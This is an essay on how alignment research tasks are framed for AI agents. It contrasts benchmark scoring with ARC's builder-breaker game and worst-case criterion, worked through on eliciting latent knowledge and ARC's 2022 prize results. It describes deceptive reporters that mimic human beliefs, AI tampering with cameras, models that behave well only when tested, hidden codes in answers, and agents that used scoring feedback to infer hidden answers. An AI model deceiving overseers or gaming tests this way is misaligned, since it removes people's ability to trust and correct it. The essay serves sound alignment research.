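# Builder–breaker games and worst-case problem statements as task formats for automated alignment research

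## Automated alignment research and the form in which its tasks are set

Alignment research studies how to build AI systems that do what their developers and users intend, and how to detect when a system does not. Chatbot users already see some of these failures, such as a model agreeing with a user's mistaken opinion or making claims that the document it was given does not support. More capable systems might mislead the people in charge of them in ways those people could not detect. The field is young and has few human researchers. Carlsmith (2025), in *Can We Safely Automate Alignment Research?*, worried that AI labour would massively speed up AI development while safety work still depended on slow, scarce humans, who would then probably run out of time. He proposed having AI systems do alignment research as well.

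In September 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published figures on how much of its research and development AI performs, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reports the main figure. On Anthropic's scale, Claude leads a task when it completes most of it from a high-level prompt while people only supervise. A Chinese news report, *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (IT之家, 2026), adds that the share had been below 1 percent in February and that Claude did not yet perform any of the measured work with full autonomy.

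Those figures cover AI development as a whole. For alignment research in particular, the best evidence comes from experiments. Earlier in 2026, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues left a team of Claude agents to work for days on the open problem of how to train a strong model with only a weaker model to supervise it. In August, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner set similar agents to work on ten common failures, including deception. Both groups called their agents automated alignment researchers, meaning AI agents that propose, run and report alignment research with little human direction.

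In the first of these experiments, Wen and colleagues had to pick the problem, build the datasets, choose the score and write the rules for submitting answers before their agents could do anything useful. The newsletter Import AI (2026) understated this work when it described proposing research directions as "the only meaningful role a human played".

### One problem, two task formats

Decisions of this kind make up a task format, the form in which a research problem is set. It specifies what the researcher may propose, what counts as success, who judges, and when the work stops. Human colleagues can leave much of this unsaid, because a colleague given a vague question will usually notice when an answer misses the point. Gaps matter more when agents work unattended for days. Wen and colleagues, for example, allowed unlimited submissions to their scoring program and did not foresee that some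 agents would use the returned scores to work out the hidden answers.

Chen and colleagues posed the problem of a model that deceives its users as a score on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test questions with a rule for marking the answers. They narrowed deception to stating, under pressure, something the model knows to be false. The model was small, with about two billion parameters. An agent could propose any program that trained it for roughly half an hour on a single processor. The program could not copy behaviour from the agent or a frontier model, use a larger model to write training data, or use the benchmark's own data.

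Success was a number. The agents had to improve the model on three tests from MASK, a public benchmark for deception, and for each test the scoring program computed

closed = (score − baseline) / (optimum − baseline),

where the baseline is the untrained model's score and the optimum is 1. A model that starts at 0.4 and reaches 0.7 has closed half of the gap. The program then took the geometric mean of the three results, so that a method which left any one test at or below its starting point scored zero overall. It also disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, arithmetic or ability to follow instructions. No person marked anything. Work stopped after 48 hours, or sooner if the scores levelled off.

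Five years earlier, Paul Christiano, then at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), had set a much larger version of the problem in *My research methodology* (2021). He calls an AI "egregiously misaligned" if it strategically deceives people and resists their attempts to correct it. He wants a training algorithm for which nobody can tell a plausible story of how it produces such an AI. The algorithm must also be competitive, which means it costs only a little more than training the same system without the safety method. Any competitive algorithm may be proposed, and a description on paper is enough to begin with.

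A person judges whether each story is plausible, without a dataset or a score. In Christiano's account, that person is mostly Christiano himself. A strange story still counts as plausible if it contradicts neither what he knows about the world nor an assumption about it that he has decided to rely on. One plausible story rules the algorithm out, even if the events in it are unlikely. Work on an algorithm ends when someone finds such a story, or when people have filled in the algorithm's details and kept trying and failing to break it, at which point Christiano would build it and see how it behaves. He put the chance of ever finding an algorithm of this kind at 25 to 50 percent.

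Success under one of these formats carries over poorly to the other. Suppose an agent finds a training recipe that brings the MASK score close to perfect. Under Christiano's format, a critic could reply with a brief story in which the model has learned to be truthful only about things people can check, because the training examples covered nothing else, and still misleads them about the rest. Perhaps no real model would turn out that way. The benchmark score would be the same whether or not the story was true, but Christiano would drop the recipe unless someone showed that the story was incoherent. Conversely, a method that survived every such story might never have been used to train a model, and Christiano expected the practical work that followed a good theoretical idea to dwarf the theory "by orders of magnitude".

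### Empirical fixes

A householder sees water dripping from the ceiling and smears sealant over the nearest crack in the roof. The ceiling stays dry through the next three rainfalls, but the householder still does not know where the water was getting in, and so has no particular reason to expect the ceiling to stay dry when the wind drives the rain from the other side.

An empirical fix in alignment is a change that removes a failure in the tests researchers ran, without an explanation of why it should work elsewhere. Such a fix is still useful, and passing a wider range of tests makes it more credible. Chen and colleagues ran wider tests when they tried their agents' methods on larger models and on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Evidence of this kind is sometimes enough, but it does not explain why a fix should work in cases no one has tested.

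In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault and could tamper with the camera through which people watch the diamond. Adding more cameras, pointed at one another, might make tampering too difficult. They think this is sensible but call it "at best an empirical contingency", since it may fail once the AI is sophisticated enough to fool all the cameras at once.

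The householder can risk being wrong, because the next leak will be noticeable and do limited damage. Alignment researchers may not get a second try. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, points out that most sciences correct their errors after encountering the consequences, and that alignment lacks a safe way to do this. An overly optimistic assessment could lead a developer to deploy a misaligned system before anyone catches the mistake. How much this should count against empirical fixes depends on how different future systems will be from the ones researchers can test now, and people disagree about that.

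### Which work has a number to raise

Some alignment research could not be framed as improving a benchmark score. In *Three types of automated alignment work*, Cotton-Barratt (2026) sorts the work by what it would take to automate it. Empirical alignment research means designing and running experiments once someone has settled what they should aim for. Conceptual alignment research uses theory or judgement to work out what that aim should be, how to reach it and how to measure it. Direct alignment work makes a particular AI system more aligned, for instance by checking its training data or supervising it during training. Cotton-Barratt compares empirical research to science and direct work to engineering, and acknowledges that the boundaries between the types are blurry.

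The two versions of the deception problem fall in different places on this map. The search for a training method that raises the MASK score is empirical research, and it shades into direct work when someone plans to release the model being trained. Christiano's alternation between algorithms and failure stories is entirely conceptual. The decision to measure deception with MASK is also conceptual, though less obviously. Cotton-Barratt counts benchmark design as conceptual work, even though researchers today usually do it alongside their experiments, because an agent could automate the rest of the experimental work without also designing the benchmarks.

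He expects empirical research to be automated first, since it needs nearly the same skills as the research that makes AI more capable. Conceptual research is harder to automate because it lacks a "verifiable signal about what constitutes progress". If he is right, developers may soon be able to automate many experiments but have few good ideas about what to measure. Wen and colleagues drew a similar lesson from their own agents, and now think the bottleneck is designing evaluations that agents can improve against without merely fitting the test.

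Several writers distinguish tasks that have a usable score from tasks that do not. Carlsmith calls the first kind "number-go-up" tasks, and contrasts them with ordinary experimental science, which people have a decent record of evaluating, and with conceptual research, which is checked mainly by humans thinking about it. Wen and colleagues call their own problem "outcome-gradable". Bowkis and colleagues make the distinction most carefully, separating two properties that are easily confused. A task is fuzzy if it lacks clear criteria of success. Deciding whether a photograph contains a bus is fuzzy, since nobody can write down the full rule, but people get the answer right and can train a model on their answers. A task is hard to supervise if it is fuzzy and people also make systematic errors in judging it.

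Adding judges helps with scattered mistakes but not with systematic ones. If the judges share a blind spot, more of them only make the wrong answer look better supported, as happened when nineteenth-century physicists accepted that light travels through an invisible aether. When an agent is trained to satisfy such judges, the errors that remain in its work will tend to be ones the judges miss.

Chen and colleagues chose problems with public benchmarks partly so that no fallible human would have to decide whether a fix had worked. This is an advantage, but people still have to decide which benchmark represents deception and how far a good score on it should reassure anyone. Bowkis and colleagues observe that humans make most of these decisions at the present early stage of automation. One decision they include, itself a hard-to-supervise task, is whether a model has improved on the property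 that researchers care about or only on the measure of it.

### A game in place of a score

An automated alignment researcher needs another task format for problems without a trustworthy numerical measure of success, and ARC's way of working is a candidate. In a builder–breaker game, one player proposes a method for making an AI system safe and the other looks for a plausible case in which it fails. ARC combined this game with a worst-case criterion, under which a method succeeds only if it works in every plausible case. ARC applied both to the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, which is to train a model to report what it knows even where humans cannot check the answer. Chen and colleagues name this problem as an example of a hard-to-supervise task. When ARC later offered money for solutions in *Prizes for ELK proposals*, it could describe a failing case for every training strategy its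 researchers had thought of, though it added that such cases "may or may not come up in practice".

ARC devised the game for people. Using it to set research tasks for AI agents might stop them from settling for empirical fixes, because passing a long list of tests doesn't answer a critic who describes a case outside the list. But somebody has to judge whether the critic's case is plausible and whether the reply to it is sound, and agents might get better at persuading that judge without getting better at alignment.

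The game might also commit the agents to one contestable view of the problem before they start work. Christiano's version assumes that strategic deception is the thing to prevent, that a safety method must add little overhead, and that even an unlikely failure rules a method out. A human researcher who rejects one of these assumptions can say so and work on something else, but an agent given them as the rules of its task may have no way to question them within the game.

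## The builder–breaker game, played on the problem of eliciting latent knowledge

ARC explained its game by playing it on the guarded diamond example, which Christiano and colleagues call the SmartVault. The SmartVault is a building full of sensors and mechanical devices that, in the right combination, can stop even a sophisticated robbery. Its owner can watch the diamond through a camera but does not know how to operate all the devices, so an AI operates them.

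The main part of this AI is the predictor, a neural network that takes in the video so far and a possible sequence of actions and predicts the video that would follow. People rate some of the predicted videos, and another model learns to predict their ratings. The AI then searches for a sequence of actions whose predicted video would get a high rating, and carries out those actions.

Some of these plans will be too complicated for the owner to understand. A plan might replace the diamond with a fake, or make the camera show a picture of an undisturbed room. The predicted video would look just as good as if the diamond were safe, and the rating depends only on the video.

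The predictor's calculations must reflect the tampering somewhere, or it could not have predicted what the camera would show afterwards. This is its latent knowledge, information that affects its predictions without appearing in them. Christiano and colleagues would extract this knowledge by adding a reporter, an extra set of output layers that uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions in plain language. The owner could ask whether the diamond was still on its pedestal and reject the plan if the answer was no, without understanding how the tampering worked.

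Their general goal is to modify any network and its training procedure so that the new network does its original job about as well and as fast, costs about as much to train, and never gives an answer that it clearly knows to be worse than another. This is difficult because people cannot check the answers to the questions that matter most.

### The five moves of a round

The builder has to find a way of training the reporter that makes it honest. A round goes as follows:

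1. The builder proposes a training strategy.
2. The breaker describes a test case, a hypothetical world in which the strategy might fail.
3. The builder describes the reporter that the strategy ought to produce in that world.
4. The breaker describes a bad reporter that it might produce instead.
5. The builder may argue that the breaker's scenario is implausible, by asking for more detail and looking for contradictions, or that training would produce the good reporter after all.

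If the builder wins this argument, the breaker has to come up with another test case. If the breaker wins, the builder needs a new strategy, though ARC often lets the builder revise the description of the good reporter first.

The simplest strategy is to train the reporter on easy questions. The builder suggests letting a weak AI run the vault, one whose attempts at tampering are so obvious that people can always tell what happened. People answer questions about these episodes, and the reporter learns to give the same answers. The builder hopes the reporter will keep answering honestly when a stronger AI does things that nobody can follow. One reason for this hope is that the predictor already represents what is going on, so the most natural way for the reporter to answer might be to put that into words.

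For a test case, the breaker supposes that the predictor and the people both reason with Bayes nets. A Bayes net is a network of nodes, each of which stands for a fact about the world, such as whether the diamond is in the room or what the voltage on a certain wire is. Arrows show which facts depend directly on which others. The net specifies how probable each value of a node is, given the values of its parents, which are the nodes whose arrows lead into it. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of a complete state of affairs:

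P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁ | parents of x₁) × … × P(xₙ | parents of xₙ).

The predictor fills in the nodes for the video so far and the planned actions, calculates the probabilities of the other nodes, and reads off its prediction of the rest of the video. The people reason the same way with a different net, except that they see the whole video and use it to work out what happened in the room.

The builder wants the reporter to be the direct translator, which converts the values of the predictor's nodes into values for the nodes in the human net. The predictor might have a node for every point in space, recording what is there, while the human net has a single node for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the SmartVault" and "inside a robber's pack". The direct translator finds the diamond's location in the predictor's nodes and answers with the human description that fits.

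The breaker replies with the human simulator. This reporter takes only the video and the actions from the predictor, and works out what a person who saw them would believe. Suppose someone asks both reporters whether the diamond is in the room:

| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays in place | The diamond | Yes | Yes |
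| A thief takes it in plain view | An empty pedestal | No | No |
| A thief takes it and fakes the picture | The diamond | No | Yes |

The training data contain no successful fakes, so both reporters answer every training question correctly and get the same loss, the measure of error that training minimizes. If people had mislabelled a few examples, the human simulator would get a lower loss, because it would reproduce their mistakes. Christiano and colleagues set this complication aside by assuming perfect labels.

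The builder has no good reply. Training might well produce the direct translator, but nobody can explain why it would, and the breaker only has to show that training could plausibly produce the human simulator instead.

### What counts as a failure

To win, the breaker has to show that the model understands the question, that its answer is clearly wrong, and that it knows the answer is wrong.

A model understands the question about the diamond if, for example, it can predict how people would answer almost any hypothetical question about diamonds and rooms. A wrong answer is clearly wrong if it concerns a concrete fact and a central example of the thing in question, such as whether the diamond is still there after a thief quickly swaps it for a fake. If someone replaces the diamond's carbon atoms one at a time over many years, people could argue about whether it is still the same diamond,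 so the breaker should choose another case. The best evidence that the model knows better is that it correctly predicts the visible effects of an event while denying that the event happened. The human simulator does this when the AI plans to leave a convincing fake on the pedestal.

Under these conditions, the players don't need a definition of knowledge. Christiano and colleagues have none, and say that human judgement is the final arbiter until someone solves the problem. In the comments on *ARC's first technical report*, the post that announced their work, a member of ARC acknowledged that it had no precise definition of an unambiguous case either, but felt much better about using ARC's definitions to settle particular counterexamples than about trying to state them formally. This seems reasonable as long as every counterexample is as plain as a missing diamond. It would be a problem if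 a strategy failed only in borderline cases, though Christiano and colleagues would count getting that far as significant progress.

### Simple test cases and rough arguments

Real neural networks do not reason with one tidy Bayes net, and Christiano and colleagues do not expect future ones to. But they want a strategy that works however the AI thinks, and an AI might reason this way about some parts of the world some of the time, so the builder cannot dismiss the test case as unrealistic. Bayes nets also make arguments easier to follow, because both players can say what an honest reporter would do. A builder who found a strategy that worked for Bayes nets would next have to handle messier kinds of reasoning.

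In *My research methodology*, Christiano adds that he has not seen an alignment scheme that relies on an AI's thinking being complicated, so he doubts that a scheme that fails for simple thinking would succeed for complicated thinking. He may be wrong, and ARC concedes on its home page that its approach "may completely miss strategies that exploit important structure in realistic ML models". For example, somebody might find a regularity in real networks that makes honest reporters easy to train, but a breaker using a Bayes net as a counterexample would reject the idea.

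A builder can defeat a test case by showing that it is inconsistent. Christiano once told a failure story in which an AI predicted everything by simulating the world in terms of atoms. He then noticed that the story was inconsistent, because the simulation would sometimes have to include the computer running it, which is impossible. But when he changed the story so that the AI reasoned about some things at a higher level, still using concepts unfamiliar to people, the original failure came back.

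Players also leave out most of the details. A builder usually starts with a rough idea that could lead to many different algorithms, such as training only on examples that people are confident about. The breaker tries to defeat all of these algorithms at once. If that is hard, the builder fills in more details, which gives the breaker more to attack. Christiano and colleagues compare this to a mathematician who leaves a proof informal, expecting to be able to formalize it if necessary. They would take a failed attempt to make a vague counterexample precise as a sign that they had trusted their intuitions too far.

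### Better answers to learn from

After losing the opening round, the builder looks for training examples that the human simulator would get wrong. To produce some, a trusted person could operate the vault, try to fool the people watching, and then label the results truthfully. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred vulnerabilities that a person could discover. The operator thinks of vulnerabilities 7, 9 and 42, and exploits number 9. An observer thinks of numbers 12, 17 and 90, finds no sign of them, and concludes that nobody has tampered with the camera. A reporter that simulated this observer would give the wrong answer, and training on the operator's label would correct it.

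The breaker then imagines a reporter that simulates a much more careful observer, who would check for all hundred vulnerabilities. No reporter can draw every possible inference, since some would take impossibly long, but this one draws the best inferences it can. On the training data it makes mistakes only where the predictor has missed the operator's trick, and the direct translator would make those mistakes too. Later, the AI running the vault might corrupt the camera's memory by exploiting a fact about transistors that no human knows. Careful thought with human concepts would not uncover this, so the reporter would answer that the diamond was safe.

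So the builder tries to extend what people know. AI assistants could help people run experiments, consider arguments and learn new concepts, and the operator could then stage tampering that an unaided person would never understand. Several researchers had already suggested ways to train such assistants safely, mostly by dividing the assistants' work into pieces small enough for a person to check. Christiano and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that these methods work.

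The breaker replies that gradient descent might discover some things at far lower cost than any kind of science that people could follow. Gradient descent is how neural networks learn, through a long series of small adjustments that each reduce the error a little. A future version of AlphaFold, the AI system that predicts protein shapes, might cost much less to train than a model that could also explain why a protein folds as it does. A solution has to be competitive, and ideally its extra cost would grow more slowly than the cost of the AI itself. The money might run out before the assistants had taught people everything the predictor had learned. The reporter could then simulate the best-informed people that the budget allowed, and would miss any tampering that depended on what they had not been taught.

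This counterexample would fail without the competitiveness requirement. ARC expects that people could eventually understand what the predictor knows, given enough time or help. It keeps the requirement because some developers would probably skip an expensive safety method.

The builder next suggests that if gradient descent learns so efficiently, perhaps people could use it to improve their own picture of the world. This strategy, called imitative generalization, is speculative. It would search possible changes to the human Bayes net for the one that lets people predict the videos best. People would then adopt the improved net and use it to operate the vault and label what happened.

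The builder hopes that the new net will add facts about transistors and leave "diamond" and "robber" as they were. But the net that predicts best might have no nodes for diamonds or robbers. It might describe everything in terms of atoms, or forecast events from principles of social behaviour without representing individual people. Christiano and colleagues worry most about messy nets that people would not recognize as more or less detailed versions of their own. Someone who adopted such a net could predict what the camera would show and still not know whether the diamond was in the room.

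"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" calls this problem an ontology mismatch, where an ontology is the set of objects and categories that a person or a model uses to describe the world. The mismatch leaves the builder where they started, with a model that makes excellent predictions but no reliable way to get from it to the facts people care about. The report does not treat this position as hopeless, and compares it to one in which aliens who were simulating our universe gave us the program. Humanity might have taken tens of thousands of years to work out the program's rules unaided, but perhaps only a few years to find which parts of it corresponded to familiar objects, and the right correspondence might be obvious once somebody found it. The builder would still have to explain how people could recognize the right correspondence for any net the breaker might choose.

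### Penalties for the wrong kind of reporter

Christiano and colleagues conclude that better data will not be enough, and consider ways to penalize the human simulator for how it works inside. The technical name for this is regularization. Training now minimizes a sum:

total = error on the training questions + penalty.

Since both reporters answer the training questions perfectly, training should favour the one with the smaller penalty.

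A complexity penalty favours the direct translator only while its rules for finding human concepts in the predictor's net are simpler than the human simulator's model of what people believe and how they reason. The breaker can make the predictor's net large enough that the penalty favours the human simulator instead. The translator's rules get longer as the net grows, while the human simulator stays the same size because it depends only on the human net. If the predictor describes the world in terms of physical fields, for example, a rule for counting the people in a room has to get from fields to atoms, then to molecules, and then to solid objects and people.

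Another possibility is to penalize reporters that would work with many different predictors. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022) explains the idea with a translator of Chinese whom you suspect of making things up. If you play the translator a recording in Klingon without saying so, an honest translator will be baffled, but a fraud will "translate" it as smoothly as everything else. Similarly, if someone rearranged the predictor's nodes, the direct translator would start to output gibberish, while the human simulator would work as before, provided it could still find the video and the actions.

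The breaker describes a reporter that checks whether it has the usual predictor, answers nonsensically if it does not, and otherwise simulates a human. This reporter has to store a description of the predictor, so a complexity penalty might still rule it out, unless the predictor is easy to describe. To defeat both this penalty and the one on reporters that work with other predictors, the breaker needs a predictor with an enormous neural net and a short description. A model of physics could be like this, because it could contain a vast number of atoms that all obey the same few laws.

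This reply has a weakness, because a good predictor must also know what rooms and people are usually like to begin with, and that knowledge takes a long description. Christiano and colleagues doubt that this saves the builder's proposal, but they consider the question unsettled. They are fairly hopeful about penalizing slow reporters, which might work if someone could find training questions on which simulating a person's reasoning takes longer than translating the predictor's.

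The test case became harder with each round. For its contest, ARC listed the difficult features added to the test case so far, including a predictor far larger than the human net and tampering that no later action could reveal. A new strategy had to work with all of them present, unless the builder could show that some were impossible or could not occur together. ARC also advised builders to expect a general attack in which the breaker assumes that the model does whatever minimizes the loss.

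### The prizes of 2022

The game can end with the builder finding a strategy that appears to work on paper, which could then be tested on real models. It can also end with the breaker finding a test case that defeats every strategy anyone can think of and makes people doubt that the problem has a solution. Christiano gave perhaps a 50 percent chance that a worst-case solution was possible, and a 25 percent chance of major progress within a year.

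In early 2022 ARC invited the public to play the builder. It offered $5,000 to $50,000 for strategies that survived all the counterexamples it had published, even if ARC could break them with a new one. ARC's *ELK First Round Contest Winners* announced $70,000 in awards after a first round of 30 proposals from 25 people. ARC's *ELK prize results* reports a final count of 197 proposals, with 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each, for a total of $274,000. No one won the $50,000 prize, which was reserved for an idea that was new to ARC and either especially promising or breakable only with a new idea.

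Some entrants noticed that the human simulator's answers depend only on the video, while the direct translator's answers also depend on what really happened. They proposed rewarding reporters whose answers varied more. ARC replied that a reporter could use the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers to choose among the stories that a person would find consistent with the video. These proposals earned at most an honourable mention, because ARC had already listed the features of the world that made this strategy possible.

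The most common idea among prizewinners was to reward a reporter for answers that helped another AI with some task, such as guessing the predictor's internal state. Random answers would help little. Because a reporter could hide a code in its choice of words, entrants restricted it to short answers and required them to be consistent. ARC then supposed that the reporter hid its code in the answers to questions that people could not settle, such as what was happening on the dark side of the moon. Questions about the moon are easy to exclude, but when people cannot tell whether somebody has tampered with the camera, the reporter can hide part of the code in its answer to that question too. ARC considered its supposition a substantial extra assumption, and gave prizes to the proposals that forced it to make one.

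Sam Marks suggested penalizing reporters that change their answers abruptly. In a series of robberies, a thief might cover the camera with a picture of the diamond, taking one second, then half a second, then a quarter, until the picture goes up between two frames of the video. Asked whether the diamond is still there, the direct translator answers no every time, while the human simulator suddenly switches from no to yes. ARC's counterexample was a predictor that stores its knowledge as sentences. Inserting the word "not" barely changes this predictor's internal state but reverses the facts it represents, so an honest reporter would have to change its answer abruptly.

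Several entries would have penalized the reporter for using too many parts of the predictor. Christiano and colleagues had already described a similar penalty and a robber who defeats it. The robber first rigs the camera so that it will always show the diamond, and will take the diamond only if nobody can find out. Once the camera is rigged, people will certainly believe the diamond is safe, but whether it will be stolen is still uncertain. A reporter that only says what people will believe can ignore everything the predictor computes after that point, so it uses less of the predictor than an honest reporter does. Other entries proposed compressing the predictor's internal state until it no longer contained enough information to reconstruct the video. ARC answered that the best compression might involve simulating people and keeping only what they would believe, though it was not sure that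 any computer could do this in a reasonable time.

Other entrants proposed training a series of reporters for increasingly powerful predictors. For a weak predictor, translation may be the simplest way to answer, and each new reporter would then need only a small change from the one before. ARC links this to a common hope among machine-learning researchers that a system that is honest early in training will stay honest. ARC objected that a predictor might acquire a completely new way of predicting alongside its old one. The reporter would then need new translation rules, and simulating a person might take less work than learning them.

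ARC's published counterexamples covered about 90 percent of the submissions. ARC acknowledged making many fuzzy judgement calls and applying slightly different standards in the two halves of the contest. It was surprised by the number and quality of the entries, and by how similar they were, since most explored approaches that ARC had also considered. The number of natural ideas to try may be limited, or the published rounds may have led entrants to similar approaches.

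Christiano and colleagues had been optimistic that by the end of 2022 they would either be much closer to a solution or understand much better what made the problem difficult. In late 2022, ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* described a different approach, which was to check whether the diamond appeared on camera for the normal reason. This required a precise notion of what it means to explain a network's behaviour, and ARC did not yet have an adequate one. ARC's *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* later called most of the approaches from 2021 "alternatives that we are no longer pursuing".

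ARC had moved on without reaching either ending. Someone who reviewed *ARC's first technical report* after the contest praised its cycle of building and breaking and thought the problem was still open. The reviewer was also glad that so many people had worked on the problem, partly because this gave the reviewer a better idea of how quickly this kind of research progresses.

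## Worst-case and average-case success

To meet the worst-case criterion that ARC applied in its contest, the builder has to establish a statement of this form:

there is a method M such that, for every plausible case c, M does not fail in c.

The average-case criterion replaces "every plausible case" with a distribution D, which specifies how often each case comes up, and a bound ε on the rate of failure:

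there is a method M such that P(M fails in c) ≤ ε, for a case c drawn at random from D.

In the worst-case statement, "there is" has to come before "for every", so that a single method must work in every plausible case. Showing that each plausible case has some method that works would be much easier, because people could then choose a method to suit their case. But a researcher who does not know how future networks will think cannot tell which case to choose for, and so needs the single method.

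A method that never fails in a plausible case also meets the average-case criterion under any distribution over those cases. The reverse is not true, since a method can do well on average and still fail in rare cases.

A "case" can be a single input to a model or a possible world, including how neural networks turn out to learn in it. The Bayes-net predictor in ARC's game is a case of the second kind. Testers can estimate a model's average failure rate by sampling many inputs and counting the failures, but they can't sample worlds, so an average over worlds is only as good as a guess about how probable each one is.

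### One failure in a million uses

Suppose a model misbehaves once in a million uses, and each use is independent of the others. The chance of seeing no failure in n uses is

(1 − 1/1,000,000)ⁿ ≈ e^(−n/1,000,000).

If a model fails on one in a million inputs, the chance that testers see no failures in 100,000 tests is about 0.90. If people then use the model ten million times after release, the expected number of failures is ten, and the chance of no failure is about 0.00005.

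A developer who had promised fewer than one failure in 100,000 uses would have kept the promise. Whether that is good enough depends on what the failures are. Ten wrong bus times would not matter much, but ten attempts to disable the company's monitoring might. Verifying such a low rate also takes many tests. To be 95 percent confident that the rate is below one in a million, testers would need about three million tests without a failure.

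This calculation assumes that the tests resemble the uses. A model that behaved well whenever it recognized a test could pass any number of them. Hilton (2024) raises this possibility in *Backdoors as an Analogy for Deceptive Alignment*, a talk about ARC's research. He points out that current methods, such as training a model on people's ratings of its answers, are good at improving average performance but give no good worst-case guarantees.

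### Why Christiano aims at the worst case

Most ways of preventing egregious misalignment depend on facts that nobody knows yet, such as what neural networks learn and how they change as they get larger. In *My research methodology*, Christiano looks for a method that would work however these facts turn out, and argues that this could be easier in some ways than looking for one that usually works. Researchers can discard bad ideas quickly, because it often takes less time to think of one way an algorithm could fail than to work out how it would behave in practice. They can also test ideas on simple or extreme examples, since a method meant to work in every case has to work in those too. And the method would have a good chance of working on future AI systems that nobody can describe today.

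A commenter doubted the first two advantages, arguing that ruling out every plausible failure seems to require understanding the algorithm's behaviour, and that solutions to toy problems often fail on real ones. Christiano replied that researchers can work quickly until they have an algorithm whose failures are hard to think of, and that they were a long way from having one. His reply is a good argument that researchers can reject algorithms quickly, but it leaves open how quickly they could come to trust one.

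Another commenter compared his method to counterexample-guided search, a technique for writing and checking software:

1. Guess a method.
2. Look for a case in which it fails.
3. Add this case to a list, and find a method that works in every case on the list.
4. Return to step 2, and stop when there is no such case.

This splits a hard problem into easier ones. Step 2 deals only with "for every", and step 3 deals only with "there is", since the list is short enough to check case by case. In software, a program can sometimes prove that no failing case remains, but Christiano would have to rely on people trying and failing to think of one.

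Christiano sets this worst-case standard only for egregious misalignment. He compares it to a computer that unzips a malicious file and starts sending its owner's keystrokes to a stranger. He thinks a programmer should be able to prevent this whatever the facts about compression turn out to be, but he would question why it should be possible to build a bridge that stays up even in the worst case. One critic replied that egregious misalignment is the default result of optimizing for almost anything, and that nobody can yet sketch a design that avoids it. Christiano agreed that it might be the default, as insecure software is, but still thought it was an avoidable mistake.

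His odds of 25 to 50 percent are for finding a strategy that "looks like it works", which could still be unsafe. He bases them largely on "a soup of optimistic intuitions", including his sense of how far his thinking had come in ten years and the fact that much of modern machine learning consists of simple algorithms that looked good on paper and then worked at scale.

### How much "plausible" lets in

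If every imaginable case is plausible, no method can succeed. If only likely cases are plausible, the worst-case criterion becomes much the same as ordinary caution. A commenter on *My research methodology* set out five grades of strictness, according to when a researcher would be satisfied with an alignment scheme:

| Grade | The researcher is satisfied when |
|---|---|
| Naive | There is a story about how the scheme works |
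| Typical case | After a hard search for failures, failure does not seem the most likely outcome |
| Worst case | After a hard search, nobody can think of a plausible failure |
| Ordinary paranoia | After a hard search, nobody can think of a logically and physically possible failure |
| Security mindset | There is also a written argument that the scheme will not fail, from concrete premises that are each very likely to be true |

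The commenter expected many AI companies to settle for the naive grade, and those with strong safety teams to reach the typical case. Christiano saw little difference between the worst case and ordinary paranoia. He thought researchers could leave the line vague, as long as the most plausible remaining failure kept getting less plausible until it was obviously absurd. He saw the security mindset as a later stopping point, and expected experiments to replace much of the theory before anyone reached it.

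Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, described a failure story that seems to apply to every algorithm. The model learns a rule of thumb that works in every circumstance the designers considered, but the rule fails when a circumstance they overlooked arises. Christiano starts from stories like this, but he also asks why the rule would lead the model to do something terrible in that circumstance. He fills in details wherever the story looks doubtful, and after a limited number of attempts he either finds a contradiction or accepts the story. Shah did not object to this method, but said that it took a fair amount of discretion and that he did not think he could do it himself. If an experienced researcher cannot reproduce these judgements from a written description and a long exchange with Christiano, an AI agent given only the description may not be able to either.

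Christiano also allows himself to rule cases out by assumption when every algorithm he can think of looks doomed. One commenter wanted to assume in this way that a certain disastrous error in a model's predictions was possible but very unlikely. The criterion would then no longer be purely worst-case, because somebody would have to estimate how unlikely the error was.

### Different reasons for assuming the worst

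A rare weakness matters more when something is searching for it. If one of a building's hundred windows has a broken latch, a gust of wind will probably miss it, but a burglar who tries every window will get in.

The AI that runs the SmartVault resembles the burglar because it searches for highly rated plans, so it is little reassurance to its owner that most possible plans involve no tampering. Gradient descent is more like the wind. It might produce a model that deceives people, but it does not search for such models, and if they are rare among the models it could produce, training will probably produce one that does not deceive people.

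The breaker can justify rejecting a strategy because of a possible human simulator on the grounds that nobody knows how rare human simulators are, and a method that works without this knowledge will work in more situations. The possibility alone is not enough, since training might hardly ever produce a human simulator. Cryptographers similarly assume that an eavesdropper reads every message, even though usually nobody is listening, because a code that is secure against a constant eavesdropper is also secure against an occasional one.

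A breaker's answer to a critic who calls a counterexample far-fetched depends on what would cause the failure. If an AI is searching for the failure, the counterexample may be likely. If the failure depends on what training happens to produce, the critic could be right that it is unlikely, and the breaker can only say that it would be better not to rely on the odds.

### From failure stories to definitions

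Computer scientists often judge algorithms by their worst case. Quicksort, for example, sorts a list by choosing one item, putting smaller items on one side of it and larger items on the other, then sorting each side the same way. It needs about 11,000 comparisons for 1,000 items in random order. But if it always chooses the first item and the list is already sorted, one side is always empty, and it needs 499,500. Nobody can dispute this counterexample, and it suggests improving the algorithm by choosing the item at random.

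Christiano acknowledges that his failure stories are less exact than a theorist's hard cases. A theorist might also start with a vague case, such as a network made of two dense clusters with only two links between them, but could write down every link if necessary, whereas nobody can write down every fact about a world. He concludes that theorists' intuitions about hard cases are better grounded than his, though he thinks the difference is usually one of degree.

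Early cryptography is a closer comparison. Researchers told stories about how someone might learn something about a secret, and only gradually arrived at definitions such as semantic security. An encryption scheme is semantically secure if seeing an encrypted message does not usefully help an eavesdropper with realistic computing power work out anything about its contents. Cryptographers could then try to prove that a scheme met this definition instead of judging each new story separately.

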